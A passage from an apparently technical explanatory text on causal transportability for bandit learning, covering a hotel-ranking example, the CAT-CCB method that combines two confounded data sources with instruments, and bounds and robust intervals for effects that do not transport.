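They also tried the method on hotel searches from Expedia, to estimate how often users would click on a hotel if it were listed first. The environments were individual hotels, with 25 as sources and 18 as targets, and the proxy was the price range. Expedia had ranked the hotels at random in some searches, which gave a benchmark. The average error was 0.044, compared with 0.051 for unadjusted pooled click rates and 0.053 for treating price as the confounder. The gain is small and depends on price having no direct effect on the ranking, and the researchers did not know how Expedia's ranking algorithm worked.

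*Transfer learning in latent contextual bandits with covariate shift through causal transportability* (Deng, Kyrki and Baumann, 2025) studies a bandit agent with a hidden context, a proxy for that context, and a context distribution that differs between environments. Transferring everything from the source led to negative transfer. Algorithms that transferred only the information permitted by the selection diagram learned faster than the baselines on synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

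### Outcome rates from one source, weights from another

The calculation for the milder hospital used recovery rates from one place and the case mix from another. Liao and colleagues extend this idea to confounded sources. Their method, CAT-CCB (causal-adjusted transportable learning for confounded contextual bandits), learns a policy for a target where nobody has yet collected outcomes.

It uses a side variable V that affects the outcome but that the action doesn't affect, such as air quality in a study of lung disease. In the first source, the outcome depends on the action, the context W and V just as in the target, but V has a different distribution. In the second source, V has the target's distribution in each context, but the outcome mechanism is different. Neither source would give the right effects alone. The method combines them in three steps:

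1. In the first source, use instruments for both A and V to find the function h(V, A, W) that gives the expected outcome when someone sets A and V.
2. In the second source, average h over V within each context. The result is the target's E\*[Y | do(A=a), W=w].
3. Collect all functions that fit the equations nearly as well as the best one, and choose the policy whose worst value across them is highest.

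The third step guards against sampling error and poor coverage, but not against confounding. The instruments are used to address confounding, and they must be independent of the hidden confounders in each context and satisfy completeness. Hidden influences on the outcome must again be additive. Liao and colleagues also treat the case where the action affects V, which requires proxies as well as instruments.

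The policy's shortfall from the best policy is at most of order √(d/N), up to logarithmic factors, where N is the size of the smaller dataset. This bound requires that the assumptions hold, that the sources cover the cases that matter, and that the true functions belong to a class with d parameters. Four times as much data therefore roughly halves the bound.

In a simulation that met the assumptions, the error in the estimated effects fell from about 1.7 with 250 records per source to 0.085 with 16,000. Versions with a part missing stopped improving:

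| Method | Error it settled at |
|---|---|
| Second source only, with instruments | 0.37 |
| Both sources pooled, no adjustment | 0.31 |
| Both sources combined, no instruments | 0.30 |
| First source only, with instruments | 0.24 |
| CAT-CCB | still falling, 0.085 at 16,000 records |

A valid instrument in the wrong environment gives the worst result, which is a precise estimate of an effect that doesn't hold in the target environment. Weaker instruments also increased CAT-CCB's shortfall.

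A version for sequences of five decisions behaved similarly. Its shortfall fell from 0.119 with 1,000 recorded sequences per source to 0.005 with 32,000, while pooling the sources without adjustment left a shortfall of about 0.44. With longer sequences, the errors of the unadjusted methods accumulated, while those of the full method stayed flat. All of these tests used small invented environments with valid instruments. They show that the parts work together, but they do not measure how often real data would meet the conditions.

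### Bounds on effects that don't transport

When an effect isn't transportable, the sources may still bound it. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* derives bounds by replacing each missing piece of a transport formula with a range. For the clinic's diagram, this gives the same bounds as before, 0.27 to 0.77 for treating, and they also hold at a hospital where only the doctors' policy differs. At the hospital with milder patients, the true effect is 0.82, outside the interval, because the bounds allow for any hidden confounder at the clinic but not for a change in how common it is. The paper's conditions exclude this case, since they require the hidden causes of the outcome to have the same distribution in both places.

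Its bandit algorithm uses these bounds to drop actions and cap indexes, much as B-kl-UCB does. In the first of three simulated tasks, the agent can set two binary variables, A₁ and A₂, and the source data come from an experiment that set only A₂. The lower bound for A₁ = 1 with A₂ = 0 is 0.83, and the upper bounds for the two combinations with A₂ = 1 are about 0.80, so the agent drops those two combinations before its first trial. An agent could never eliminate an action this way using the clinic's file, but it can here because the experiment randomised A₂, which leaves only A₁ confounded.

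Over 50,000 trials, the average regret was 47.94, compared with 130.16 for an agent that knew the causal diagram but had no source data. In the second task, the bounds eliminated nothing, but the caps alone reduced regret to 38.6 per cent of the comparison agent's. One of the caps came from an experiment on variables that the target agent could not set. This cap is valid because the best result with more control is an upper limit on what an agent with less control can achieve. In the third task, regret was 95.69, compared with 173.62.

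A source experiment that didn't record severity can also bound the effect at the milder hospital. Suppose surveys show that half the patients at the source clinic are severely ill, compared with a fifth at the target hospital. The recovery rate with treatment in the experiment was 0.70, so the unknown rates for severe and mild cases must average 0.70. Reweighting every possible pair of rates to the target's mix of patients gives a recovery rate there of 0.52 to 0.88 with treatment, and the same method gives 0.28 to 0.82 without it. If mild cases recover at least as often as severe ones, the lower ends rise to 0.70 and 0.55. The intervals still overlap, but each contains the true recovery rate.

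Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, point out that even a transportable effect cannot be computed without data from the target, because the formula needs the target's case mix. They propose intervals that hold for every target within a stated distance of the source. If the clinic's experiment recorded severity, and between 10 and 40 per cent of the target's patients are severely ill, treating everyone gives 0.74 to 0.86 and treating nobody gives 0.60 to 0.75. These intervals overlap slightly, but treatment is better by 0.11 to 0.14 at every case mix in that range.

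Their method does this for whole models instead of one effect at a time. It learns a single transformation of the source model and uses that transformation's worst-case error to calculate an interval for each effect. It has a practical algorithm for linear models with additive noise. On synthetic data and a real ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true values. Stating in advance which way the target would differ made the intervals several times narrower in cases where they were informative both with and without that information. The user has to supply the distance, which, like Λ in a sensitivity analysis, can't come from the source data.

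Data from the target eventually make some of these bounds unnecessary. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim show that, with enough labelled target cases, a learner can estimate P\*(y | w) more precisely than bounds from the sources allow, so the bounds no longer improve its predictions. But if the target's records are confounded too, collecting more of them won't identify the effect of an action, and the agent would still need an instrument, a proxy or trials of its own.
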